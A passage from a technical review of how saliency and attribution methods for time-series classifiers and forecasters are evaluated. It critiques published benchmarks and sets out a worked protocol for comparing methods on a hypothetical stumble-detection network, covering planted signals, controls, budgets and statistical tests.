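KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods fail the first criterion and pass the second. ShapTime and TS-MULE fail both. Dynamask, FIT and WinIT never wrongly attribute importance to $x_1$, but FIT and WinIT miss its real effect in $f_2$.

The paper calls these last three the most promising starting point, but this overstates the evidence. A method that returned zero for everything would get the same scores as FIT and WinIT, and the tables contain no scores for $x_2$ that would distinguish them. The verdicts also depend on counting any score above zero, so TS-MULE fails $f_1$ with a score of 0.01 and Dynamask passes $f_2$ with the same score.

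### Why SHAP gets two different answers

The paper also states a theorem that SHAP wrongly credits $x_1$ in $f_1$, no matter how the method fills in absent cells. KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 contradicts the theorem for the usual way of filling them in.

That usual shortcut replaces a missing $x_2$ with values from other recordings, regardless of $x_1$. Adding $x_1$ never changes the output of $f_1$, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero. Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead replaces a missing $x_2$ with its expected value given $x_1$. If the readings average zero, adding $x_1$ first moves the expected forecast from 0 to $\beta\delta x_1$, and adding it second changes nothing. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, $\tfrac12\beta\delta x_1$.

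The second version meets the first criterion because it uses only the model's behaviour on data that can occur, and so treats $f_1$ and $f_3$ alike, but it fails the second criterion. The shortcut does the reverse, so neither version of SHAP meets both criteria.

### The function or its behaviour on real data

A defender of gradients can reply that $-0.25$ correctly describes $f_3$, because the output falls by 0.25 if $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ stays the same. No recording contains that combination, but the function is still defined there.

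Whether the score is wrong therefore depends on what it is supposed to explain. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs a score that explains the function itself, because a false reading of $x_1$ changes the output of $f_3$ but not that of $f_1$. A doctor who asks which parts of normal recordings drive the predictions needs a score that explains the model's behaviour on real data, where $f_1$ and $f_3$ give the same predictions.

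The second criterion has a separate problem when one input is an exact function of another. In the data for $f_3$, $x_1$ determines $x_2$, so $x_2$ adds no information and must score zero too. This holds even for $f_1$, whose formula contains only $x_2$. Every cell then scores zero, although the forecast varies between recordings.

Twelve-lead heart recordings have this structure because lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, and each of the six limb leads can be calculated from the others. Taken literally, the second criterion gives all six a score of zero. The first criterion also matters here, since adding any nonzero multiple of (III − II + I) to a network's output would change the gradients for all three leads but none of its predictions on proper recordings.

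Such terms can arise in ordinary training. Suppose that channels 1 and 2 are identical and a linear model, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, has to reproduce their common value. Any two weights that add up to 1 achieve this. Because the channels are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. A model that starts with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 ends with 1.2 and −0.2, while one that starts with −0.5 and 0.3 ends with 0.1 and 0.9. The two models make identical predictions, but the gradient map ranks channel 1 higher for the first model and channel 2 higher for the second. Replacing one channel with zero gives the same conflicting rankings, because it creates a recording in which the copies differ.

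This could explain some of the disagreement between training runs that Arends and colleagues found. They used eight leads, which removed the exact dependence, but neighbouring readings in a heartbeat are still nearly equal.

Scoring correlated channels as a group avoids the problem. Setting both copies to zero gives an input that could occur, and both models then lose the same amount. However, the map no longer shows which of the two channels the model used.

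The July paper recommends a larger table, with a score for each pair of input channel and forecast channel at each time lag. Nobody has yet built a version that meets both criteria in general. The paper's proposed benchmark is easier to implement. It uses a linear forecasting model with several channels and known coefficients, and counts the links that an explanation adds or misses.

### Measuring the answer on a trained network

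One-line formulas are much simpler than the networks that people want explained. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) instead used a trained model and measured how much it depended on each part of the input. They test explanations against the features that influence the model, which they distinguish from the features that determine the label in the data.

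Their time series come from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird pictures made from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training pictures include birds with parts missing, so removing a part does not produce an unfamiliar input. The series are made as follows:

1. Reduce the picture to a black-and-white silhouette.
2. Follow the outline and record the distance of each point from the centre. This gives a single channel of up to 1,251 steps.
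3. Remove one part from the picture and trace the outline again, keeping the same centre.
4. Run the model on both series. The drop in its output is the true importance of that part.

The model was MultiRocket, a relative of ROCKET, with a linear classifier on top. It reached an F1 score of 0.63 on 47 kinds of bird. The low score matters less here than in a planted-signal test, because the right answers follow from what the model computes, even when its prediction is wrong.

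When a map distributes importance exactly as the answer key does, overlap is 1 and divergence is zero. The ranking score is 0.5 for random maps.

| Method | Overlap | Ranking | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| T-SHAP, selected regions | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

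RISE covers the series with 1,000 random masks and scores each step by the model's average output when that step stays visible. Its masks hide smooth, fairly long stretches, much like those that a wing or tail occupies. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues credit RISE's success to measuring the effects of masking directly. They blame KernelSHAP's failure on treating every time step as independent, and perhaps on the small set of class averages it used as a reference.

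Scoring each step separately cannot fully explain KernelSHAP's overlap of 0.007, since LIME also scored single steps and came second. A map would get that overlap if it put all its importance on nine of the 1,251 steps while the true importance was spread evenly. KernelSHAP may therefore have returned only a few non-zero scores, which would be due to its settings.

The lead over T-SHAP, which scores whole windows, is harder to judge because the study doesn't include a flat map, one with the same score everywhere, for comparison. If the important parts covered 40 per cent of the outline evenly, a flat map would get an overlap of 0.40 and a divergence of 0.92. LIME and the window version of T-SHAP are close to those values. The ranking scores are clearer, and only RISE and LIME beat chance on them.

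The answer key also favours masking over Shapley values. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing only one changes nothing, so the key gives both a score of zero. A perfect Shapley method would give each half the credit. Removing a part can also shorten the outline, which moves all later points to earlier steps. The measured drop then includes the effect of that shift, even if the centre is kept fixed.

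### Planted events in forecasting

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) obtained a known answer in another way in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*. Their forecasting model, IB-Forecast, divides each channel into short patches and opens or closes a gate for each one. The forecast uses only the open patches and each channel's average, spread and usual daily pattern, so the open gates show which patches feed the forecast. Closed patches can still affect it indirectly, because the network that sets the gates takes all the patches as input.

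To test explanations of this model, Zheng and colleagues generated recordings with four channels and 96 time steps, from which the model had to forecast the next 24. Each channel has its own level, a repeating daily cycle and some irrelevant waves. With a probability of one half, it also contains an event that affects its future. The event takes one of three forms:

- a pulse of 6 steps
- the same pulse plus a decoy, which is a weaker and noisier copy elsewhere in the channel
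- a ramp of 24 steps

The decoy shows how a planted answer can differ from the model's behaviour. It helps predict the future, but the answer key counts it as wrong. With a weak penalty on open gates, the model used the decoy, and its gates scored between 0.09 and 0.36 against the key, where chance is 0.5. A faithful map of that model would have had to mark the decoy and would have scored just as poorly. A stronger penalty made the model ignore the decoy and raised the score to between 0.85 and 0.88.

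Zheng and colleagues also ran a removal test on real data, using hourly and 15-minute readings from electricity transformers and a set of weather measurements. They first deleted the 14 to 20 per cent of the input that each method ranked highest, then instead kept only that share. The score is the change in the forecast when that share is deleted minus the change when only that share is kept. The first three columns give the area under the ROC curve for the planted events, and the last three the removal score.

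| Explanation | Pulse | Decoy | Ramp | Hourly | 15-minute | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| TIMING | 0.524 | 0.530 | 0.424 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Extrmask | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.566 | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.260 |
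| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random control | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |

The gates do well because the model was built to depend on them. Among the attribution methods, occlusion scores highest in every column except weather, partly because it replaced blocks of the same length as the model's patches. The learned-mask methods find the pulses reasonably well but do poorly on the real data, even though Zheng and colleagues gave them the right number of cells to keep.

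TIMING's near-random results on the planted events come from its default settings. At each step, it holds 50 segments of at least 10 readings each at their actual values. That is at least 500 readings, counting overlaps, in a table of 384 cells, so almost nothing is left to vary. On the real data, Zheng and colleagues used the best of three settings.

Every method scores badly on the ramps. The future depends only on how far the ramp rises, so a model can predict it from a few of the ramp's points, but the answer key includes all 24 steps. On the pulses, a forecaster that could use the whole window had about half the error of Zheng and colleagues' model, so their model may also have missed some of the planted events.

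### A forecasting test that a fixed ranking could pass

Researchers have tested most forecasting explanations without a known right answer. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (*NVExplain*, 2026) explained the forecasts of MOMENT, a large general-purpose forecasting model, on four public datasets. They replaced the highest-ranked input time steps with the average and checked each of the 72 forecast steps. A forecast step passed if its value changed enough, and clearly more than when they replaced random or low-ranked input steps. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps that passed.

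| Method | Transformer | Exchange rates | Flu cases | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Random control | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

NVExplain measures how much the model's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward. But its printed formula scores each lag with a running total of these changes, none of which can be negative. The total never decreases from one lag to the next, so the lags rank in the same order for every recording and model, though the scores rise more steeply for some than for others.

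In the map Li and colleagues show for the weather data, the most recent readings score highest. Replacing the last readings before a forecast usually changes the forecast a lot, whatever the model has learned. A ranking that always puts the newest readings first would therefore be a much harder control to beat than random scores, and it might pass the test as often as NVExplain does.

### When the class depends on a frequency

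A map over time can also be correct and still useless. Suppose a model measures how strongly a recording oscillates at a frequency $\omega$:

$$S=\Big(\sum_t x_t\cos\omega t\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_t x_t\sin\omega t\Big)^2$$

If the recording is a steady wave, $x_t=A\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$, that completes whole cycles over $T$ steps, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives

$$R_t=\frac{A^2T}{2}\cos^2(\omega t+\varphi)$$

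These scores add up exactly to the output, as they should. The map shows a bright stripe at every crest and trough. A reader cannot tell from the map whether the model responds to the frequency, the height of the wave or the shape of individual crests. No other set of scores over time would show this either, because the property belongs to the whole recording.

*What about the Latent Space?* (2023) applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP to several networks, using ten kinds of artificial data. In four of them, the class depended on a short pattern at some point in the series. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or height of the main wave. The study found that the saliency maps for these six were not interpretable.

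The networks had mostly learned these classes well. A convolutional network reached 96 per cent accuracy on frequency and on phase, and over 99 per cent on height, but only 62 per cent on the short patterns, where maps over time should work best. The LSTM was at chance on phase, with 52 per cent, so its maps for that task provide little evidence about the attribution methods.

If several methods give unreadable maps, *What about the Latent Space?* recommends counterfactuals. In its examples, similar recordings from the other class made differences in height and phase visible. If the relevant property is already known, the paper suggests calculating it first and scoring it directly.

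### Scoring frequencies instead of time steps

An existing model can be explained by frequency without retraining. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, put a conversion step in front of it. If $F$ turns a recording into its frequencies and $F^{-1}$ turns them back, the combined model is

$$M'(z)=M\big(F^{-1}(z)\big),\qquad z=F(x)$$

It gives the same predictions as $M$, but its inputs are frequencies, so any attribution method will score the frequencies instead. For the single-frequency model above, the stripes become one bright entry.

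Rezaei and Liu also use this device to convert a recording into the differences between successive readings, so that flat stretches become zeros, the usual reference value. On a heart recording, this removed distracting scores from the quiet parts and left those on the beat, but it would also hide a pause that affected the model's output.

Rezaei and Liu assume that sparser explanations are easier to understand, and suggest choosing the representation automatically by a measure such as sparsity. A sparse map can still be wrong, so its faithfulness needs a separate check.

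*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) compared such maps with a known answer. Its method splits a recording into overlapping 16-step windows and scores each frequency in each window. In its artificial data, class 1 starts with a slow wave and ends with a fast one, class 2 does the reverse, and class 3 has a medium-speed wave in the middle. A map over time alone would mark the same two stretches for classes 1 and 2.

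Averaged over three networks, LIME had a precision area of 0.49 and a recall area of 0.43, and KernelSHAP had 0.44 and 0.43. The best variant of Chung and colleagues' method reached 0.55 and 0.49. Even with the right kind of map, the explanations matched only about half of the answer key. Some of the shortfall may come from the key itself, which ranks frequencies by their strength in the recording, because a network could use only the first 16 steps to tell all three classes apart.

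On nine real datasets, removing the top-ranked item lowered the class probability by 0.146 for LIME's frequency maps and 0.139 for its time maps. For KernelSHAP, the drops were 0.128 and 0.131. These differences are much smaller than the variation between networks. However, removing one frequency from a window alters the recording less than blanking the whole window, so an equal drop favours the frequency maps.

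Both of these frequency methods were tested on single-channel data. With several channels, the hidden property can be a relationship between signals. If the class depends on whether a wave reaches one lead before another, each lead can contain the same frequencies at the same strength in both classes. Scoring every frequency in every lead would not reveal that the model relied on the delay.

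## How to set up a fair comparison

In this hypothetical example, an engineer has trained a network to detect stumbles from two motion sensors, one on the thigh and one on the shin. Each sensor measures rotation around three axes, so there are six channels. Two seconds of data at 100 readings per second fill a table of 1,200 cells. The engineer wants to choose between four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Shapley value sampling, feature ablation and a learned mask. Each step of the comparison guards against a fault found in real benchmarks.

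### State what the map is for

The engineer in this example suspects that the network relies on vibrations from a loose strap, so the map has to be faithful to this network, and the tests should use it without retraining. If the aim were a cheaper product with fewer sensors, it would make more sense to train new networks on the channels each method selects, as Serramazza and colleagues did with the barbell data.

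The purpose also determines how to rank the cells. A map of the evidence for a stumble should rank the highest positive scores first, while a map of everything that affects the output should rank cells by absolute score. When Jang and colleagues changed only this ranking, Integrated Gradients went from an ordinary result to the best one. The engineer should therefore choose the ranking and the main score before seeing any results.

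### Plant a signal that needs two channels

Real recordings show whether a method works on realistic data, but they have no answer key, so the engineer also needs artificial ones. The *xaitimesynth* package, which Baer released in March 2026, builds each recording as a sum, $x = n + f$. The background $n$ can be noise, a random walk or a seasonal wave, and the pattern $f$ is zero outside a chosen window. The package saves the window as the answer key. Five steps of one channel might look like this:

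| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background $n$ | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Pattern $f$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recording $x$ | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Answer key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The package's introductory example has a pulse in one class and a short wave in the other, all in one channel. For the stumble detector, the class should depend on two channels and on order in time. One way is to put a 40-step ramp in a thigh channel at a random moment in the first half of the recording, and another in a shin channel in the second half. Each ramp either rises from −1 to 1 or falls from 1 to −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The recording is normal if both ramps go the same way and a stumble if they go opposite ways.

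Neither channel is enough to identify the class on its own. Averages and spreads aren't either, because a rising and a falling ramp contain the same values in reverse order. The package assigns patterns by class, so the engineer can define the four combinations of ramps as four classes and then merge them into two. The engineer can generate the two halves separately and join them.

Precision is a fairer score than recall here, because a faithful saliency map need not mark all 80 cells in the answer key (6.7 per cent of the table). The middle of a ramp is close to zero whether the ramp rises or falls, and the middle half carries only an eighth of the information about direction. Once a network has located the ramps, it can reach 95 per cent accuracy from the four outermost cells of each.

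Before computing any maps, the engineer can also check that the network relies on the ramps. Redrawing the noise everywhere outside the ramps should leave the prediction unchanged, and reversing one ramp should switch it to the other class. Both kinds of altered recording look just like the training data, so distribution shift cannot explain the result.

### Rule out easy solutions and train several networks

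A linear model solved the recreated 2020 data perfectly, so the engineer should try simple models on both datasets. Useful ones are a ridge classifier, a classifier given only each channel's average and spread, and a network trained on recordings with their time steps shuffled. On the ramp data, all three should be right about half the time. If the ridge classifier gets 90 per cent on the real recordings and the network 93, those recordings can test whether a method finds the right sensor, but only weakly test whether it handles time.

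The next step is to train several types of network, because an explainer's score can depend on the classifier. A sensible set would be a convolutional network that mixes all the channels at once, another that filters them separately first, an LSTM and a Transformer. Training each one five times gives 20 networks per dataset. *ShapeX* (2025), which introduces an explainer based on characteristic shapes, repeated its tests with an LSTM, a convolutional network and MultiRocket, and the scores of the competing explainers changed markedly between classifiers.

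Networks with similar accuracy can differ in how easy they are to explain. In *Don't get me wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025) varied the regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. On FordA, networks with accuracies within about one percentage point had clearly different faithfulness scores. The engineer should therefore keep regularisation settings fixed within each type of network and report them.

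### Give every method the same reference, unit and budget

After standardisation, each channel has a mean of zero, so all four methods can use zero as the reference value. Learned-mask methods often come with their own replacement values, such as a moving average, so the engineer should run the mask both with zeros and with those values. The removal test needs at least one replacement other than zeros, such as segments from other recordings, because a test that uses only zeros favours methods that also use zeros.

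A common unit could be a ten-step segment of one channel, which gives 120 units. For Integrated Gradients, the engineer can add up the signed scores of the cells in each segment. Larger units limit the precision that any method can reach. A 40-step ramp usually touches five segments, and a map that marks exactly those five has a precision of 0.8.

Computing budgets are harder to equalise, because the methods spend them differently. One gradient calculation costs roughly as much as three ordinary runs of the model. On that basis, two budgets would buy the following:

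| Method | Cost in model runs | With 150 runs | With 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3 per point on the path | 50 points | 1,000 points |
| Shapley value sampling | 120 per random order | 1 order | 25 orders |
| Feature ablation | 120 in total | complete | complete |
| Learned mask | 3 per training step | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |

Either budget can be fair. The larger one does not improve feature ablation, but Shapley value sampling will be very noisy with a single order. Reporting both budgets shows whether a method is poor or has just had too few runs, which the results for KernelSHAP with 25 runs could not show. *CoLaX* (November 2026), which introduces a new explainer, reports running times in seconds. These are useful too, but they depend on the hardware and the quality of the code.

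### Tune the methods equally

Leaving every method at its default settings is simple, but it may not make a comparison fair, because the defaults were usually chosen for other data. In *Time to Focus* (2022), Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues used default settings for twelve methods "to ensure fairness", arguing that tuning requires knowledge of the data that a user may not have. They attribute the weak results of LIME and Dynamask partly to their settings. They also had to cut Dynamask's training from 1,000 rounds to 100, because the default would have taken ten times as long.

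The engineer could instead try up to ten settings per method and choose among them using recordings from people who appear in neither the networks' training data nor the final test. The engineer should choose with a removal test, since an answer key would not exist in practice. That test should use a different replacement value from the final test, because otherwise the tuning may fit the methods to the quirks of a single value. Feature ablation has few settings, so it will need fewer than ten tries.

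### Score moments and channels separately

Let $G$ be the planted cells and $G_T$ the time steps that contain at least one of them. The share of all saliency that lies on planted cells is the product of a time score and a channel score:

$$\frac{\sum_{(i,t)\in G}|R_{i,t}|}{\sum_{i,t}|R_{i,t}|}=\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{t\in G_T}\sum_i|R_{i,t}|}{\sum_{i,t}|R_{i,t}|}}_{\text{right moment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{(i,t)\in G}|R_{i,t}|}{\sum_{t\in G_T}\sum_i|R_{i,t}|}}_{\text{right channel}}$$

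On the ramp data, a random map gets 0.40 for time and 0.17 for channels, which multiply to 0.067. Two bad maps show why the separate scores are useful:

| Map | Right moment | Right channel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six channels, only during the ramps | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Only the two ramp channels, at every step | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The products are nearly equal, although the first map is the stripe that Ismail and colleagues found and the second makes the opposite error.

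The engineer should evaluate several controls in the same way as the explanation methods. One gives random scores to single cells, and another gives them to whole segments to match the blur of the real maps. A third scores each cell by its distance from zero, without using a model. A fourth uses the same map for every recording, to test whether the answer is always in the same place. The engineer should also state exactly how each control assigns scores. *TimeSliver* (2026), which introduces a classifier with built-in explanations, has a "random" control that assigns "uniform attribution scores across time points". This could mean scores drawn from a uniform distribution or the same score everywhere. If every score is the same, the ranking depends on how the software breaks ties.

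### Use more than one kind of test

Löffler and colleagues compared nine methods on two convolutional networks and six classification datasets, at least one of them multichannel. They used five measures, plus a sixth for a task in which a network labels every time step of recordings from an electric screwdriver:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the output before and after replacing the highest-scored readings |
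| Sanity | maps before and after scrambling the network's weights |
| Class sensitivity | maps for the most likely and the least likely class |
| Robustness | maps before and after small changes to the input |
| Stability within a class | maps of different recordings from the same class |
| Localisation | the map and the labelled stretch of the recording |

No method did well on everything. Grad-CAM was above average on faithfulness when the test replaced individual readings, but comparatively weak when the test replaced sequences. Guided Backpropagation often gave similar maps before and after the weights were scrambled. SmoothGrad's maps varied a lot between recordings of the same class, although in the heart study by Arends and colleagues they agreed best between networks from different training runs. These results don't conflict, since the second is about differences between networks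 rather than recordings.

Löffler and colleagues recommend first discarding any method that fails on faithfulness or sanity, then looking at class sensitivity and robustness, and using the last two measures only for the methods that remain. This order makes sense because a map can be stable and well placed without reflecting the network. On FordB with one of the networks, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME passed the first stage. But random maps also did very well on sanity and reached 0.57 on faithfulness, which Löffler and colleagues take as a sign that the faithfulness scores are not entirely reliable.

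Their reason for then dropping Integrated Gradients, that its maps for the two classes were too similar, is less convincing. FordB has only two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If plain gradients and Integrated Gradients are used to explain these probabilities, each method's scores for one class are exactly the negative of its scores for the other, and the measure can't separate the two methods. It can do so only if they are used to explain the network's raw class scores. Similar maps can also be correct, as in the stumble data, where the same two ramps determine both classes.

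Mercier and colleagues had found a similar split with one convolutional network and six datasets. Methods that alter the input gave steadier maps and usually needed fewer cells to restore the original prediction. Gradient methods were faster and did slightly better on infidelity, which measures how poorly the scores predict the change in output when the input is altered. On average, though, the worst method's infidelity was only 7.2 per cent above the best, with 100 test recordings per dataset.

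Two of their datasets also show why the earlier steps matter. On FaceDetection (144 channels, two classes), the network's F1 score on the full test set was only 0.60, so it had learned little that a map could explain. On a set of recordings with single-point anomalies, every method restored 90 per cent of the predictions with 1 per cent of the cells. If the network already classifies an all-zero recording as normal, randomly chosen cells might restore as many predictions, but the published tables contain no random control.

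For the stumble detector, the comparison should rely mainly on the planted-signal score and the removal test. The removal test should run in both orders, since *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas) showed that looking only at the high-scored readings can mislead. Scrambling the weights is a useful check but should not be used to rank the methods. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) offers two improved versions of that check. One averages maps over noisy copies of the input, and the other avoids measuring the similarity between maps. Robustness can take the longest to compute. For one network and dataset, Löffler and colleagues' calculation reached its 12-day limit.

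### Choose the software and check it

No single package covers the whole comparison. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, reviewed six packages, including the three in the middle of this table:

| Package | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | general attribution methods for PyTorch, two measures of quality | methods for time series, data with an answer key |
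| Quantus | 36 measures, access to 26 methods from other packages | methods for time series, a generator of artificial series |
| TSInterpret | 16 methods, plots, support for three machine-learning libraries | measures of quality |
| Time Interpret | 18 methods, 17 measures, ready-made datasets | a tool for designing new planted signals |
| xaitimesynth | a generator with answer keys, eight measures of overlap | attribution methods, removal tests |

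The engineer could build the ramps with xaitimesynth, compute most of the maps with Captum and take the removal tests from Time Interpret. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) suits the protocol because the user can choose the replacement values, and the removal test can give less weight to altered recordings that look unlike the rest of the data. *TSInterpret* (Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma, 2022) puts more emphasis on a common interface and on a suitable plot for each kind of explanation. Its companion, XTSC-Bench (Höllig and colleagues), adds pre-trained networks and measures from Quantus, but the only networks included are a convolutional network and a small LSTM.

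Peter and colleagues counted 52 measures across the packages. Only two were developed for time series, and none was designed for maps that score frequencies. The method in *Timeseries Saliency Maps*, from the EPFL Center for Digital Trust, can produce such maps from an existing model, but an engineer would still have to design the test for them.

Even a well-known method can give different results in different software. Peter and colleagues trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block from twelve-lead recordings and ran Integrated Gradients on it in two packages, with a zero reference and 50 points in both. Over 443 recordings, the rank correlation between the two packages' maps averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5. The top 5 per cent of cells overlapped by 0.26 (shared cells divided by all cells in either set), compared with about 0.03 for unrelated maps. Four other methods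 gave identical maps across packages.

Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause. One package may have kept the signs of the scores while the other discarded them. If positive and negative scores were equally common and equally large, this difference would give a rank correlation of about zero and an overlap of 0.33, which is not far from what they found. They note that only one package highlighted the M-shaped wave that doctors look for, but this only makes its scores plausible and doesn't show which calculation is right. Completeness is a better check, and the engineer can test in minutes whether the scores for a few recordings add up as they should.

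### Report each class and each training run

Replacing one ramp with noise makes the classes impossible to tell apart. If the network then predicts "normal" by default, the removal test will show a large drop for stumbles and none for normal steps, even if the saliency maps are perfect. The engineer should therefore report the two classes separately, as Baer and colleagues' work suggests.

The uncertainty should reflect the number of training runs as well as the number of recordings. For example, if Shapley value sampling beats feature ablation by 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, −0.01 and 0.04 in five runs of the same network type, the average lead is 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.059. Pooling thousands of recordings from the five runs as if they were independent would give a much narrower interval, but it would leave out the variation due to starting weights.

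### Compare methods across datasets

Results on the ramps and one set of leg recordings would not show which method is best in general. For that, the engineer needs more datasets, for instance from the UEA archive, which has 30 multichannel ones. The usual procedure ranks the methods on each dataset and averages the ranks. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a statistics package, gives the gap between two average ranks that counts as significant:

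$$CD=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ the number of datasets and $q_\alpha$ a value from a statistical table. With four methods and ten datasets, the gap must be at least 1.48 places at the 5 per cent level. With twelve methods and six datasets, as in the study by Mercier and colleagues, it must be at least 6.8 places, so a study of that size can establish very little about the order of the methods.

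A method's rank also depends on which other methods are included, as *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) points out. Suppose method A beats B on six of ten datasets and loses on the other four. This is weak evidence that A is better. Now add three methods that fall between A and B on the six datasets and below both on the other four. A then ranks four places above B on six datasets and one place below it on four, an average lead of 2.0 places. The gap required for significance with five methods is 1.93, so A's lead now counts as significant, although neither method's results have changed.

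*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) recommends tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared. The sign test counts wins and losses, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of the differences. For six wins and four losses, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.75, which is no evidence of a difference.

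Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false finding, so the significance threshold has to be stricter. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) distinguishes comparing one method with all the others from comparing every pair, and notes that the correction makes differences harder to find when there are many methods. Four methods form six pairs, so the simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by six. Even a method that wins on every dataset then needs at least eight datasets to reach significance. The datasets should also be independent. The 70 artificial datasets from 2020 are variations on one design, so they should not count as 70 separate pieces of evidence.

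### Why average ranks can hide the network

Ranks show the order of the methods but not how well any of them works. These invented precision scores for the ramp data illustrate the problem:

| Network | Shapley value sampling | Integrated Gradients | Feature ablation | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, separate channels | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Convolutional, mixed channels | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
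| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Changing the network alters the score by 0.50, while changing the explanation method alters it by at most 0.07. The average ranks suggest clear differences between the methods, but they don't show this larger effect of the network. Ranking the methods within each network removes anything they have in common there, including the fact that all their maps of the LSTM are poor. An engineer building a new product would gain far more from changing the network than from changing the explanation method.

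Averaging a method's scores over several networks can also hide how much its performance depends on the network. *TimeSliver* follows good practice in using four network types with accuracies within 3 to 4 per cent of one another, but it then averages each method's scores over all four. A reader cannot tell from such an average whether a method works moderately well on every network or fails completely on one. A table with one row per network and one column per method would show the difference.

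### Models that the benchmarks leave out

Most studies test convolutional networks, LSTMs and Transformers trained from scratch, and a few add relatives of ROCKET. Löffler and colleagues found little difference between their two classification networks, but both were convolutional. They left LSTMs and simple multilayer perceptrons out of the classification tests because preliminary maps were noisy or faded away. Leaving them out makes the comparison easier to run, but it removes the networks on which the methods fail. They did include an LSTM in the screwdriver task, and no method worked reliably on it, although Grad-CAM's maps of the other network matched the labelled stretches almost perfectly.

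None of the classification benchmarks discussed here scores saliency maps for a large pretrained time-series model. Li and colleagues came closest with their test on MOMENT, which covered forecasting and ranked time steps but not channels.

The usual removal test would also need adjusting for these models, because many of them rescale each recording by its own mean and standard deviation. Take a channel with noise of standard deviation 1 and a burst of standard deviation 5 that covers a tenth of the recording. Replacing the burst with zeros lowers the channel's standard deviation from 1.84 to 0.95, so after rescaling, the untouched noise is nearly twice as large as before. This alone may change the output. The engineer could run the test again with the original mean and standard deviation held fixed, and the difference between the two results would show how much of the change in output comes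 from the rescaling.
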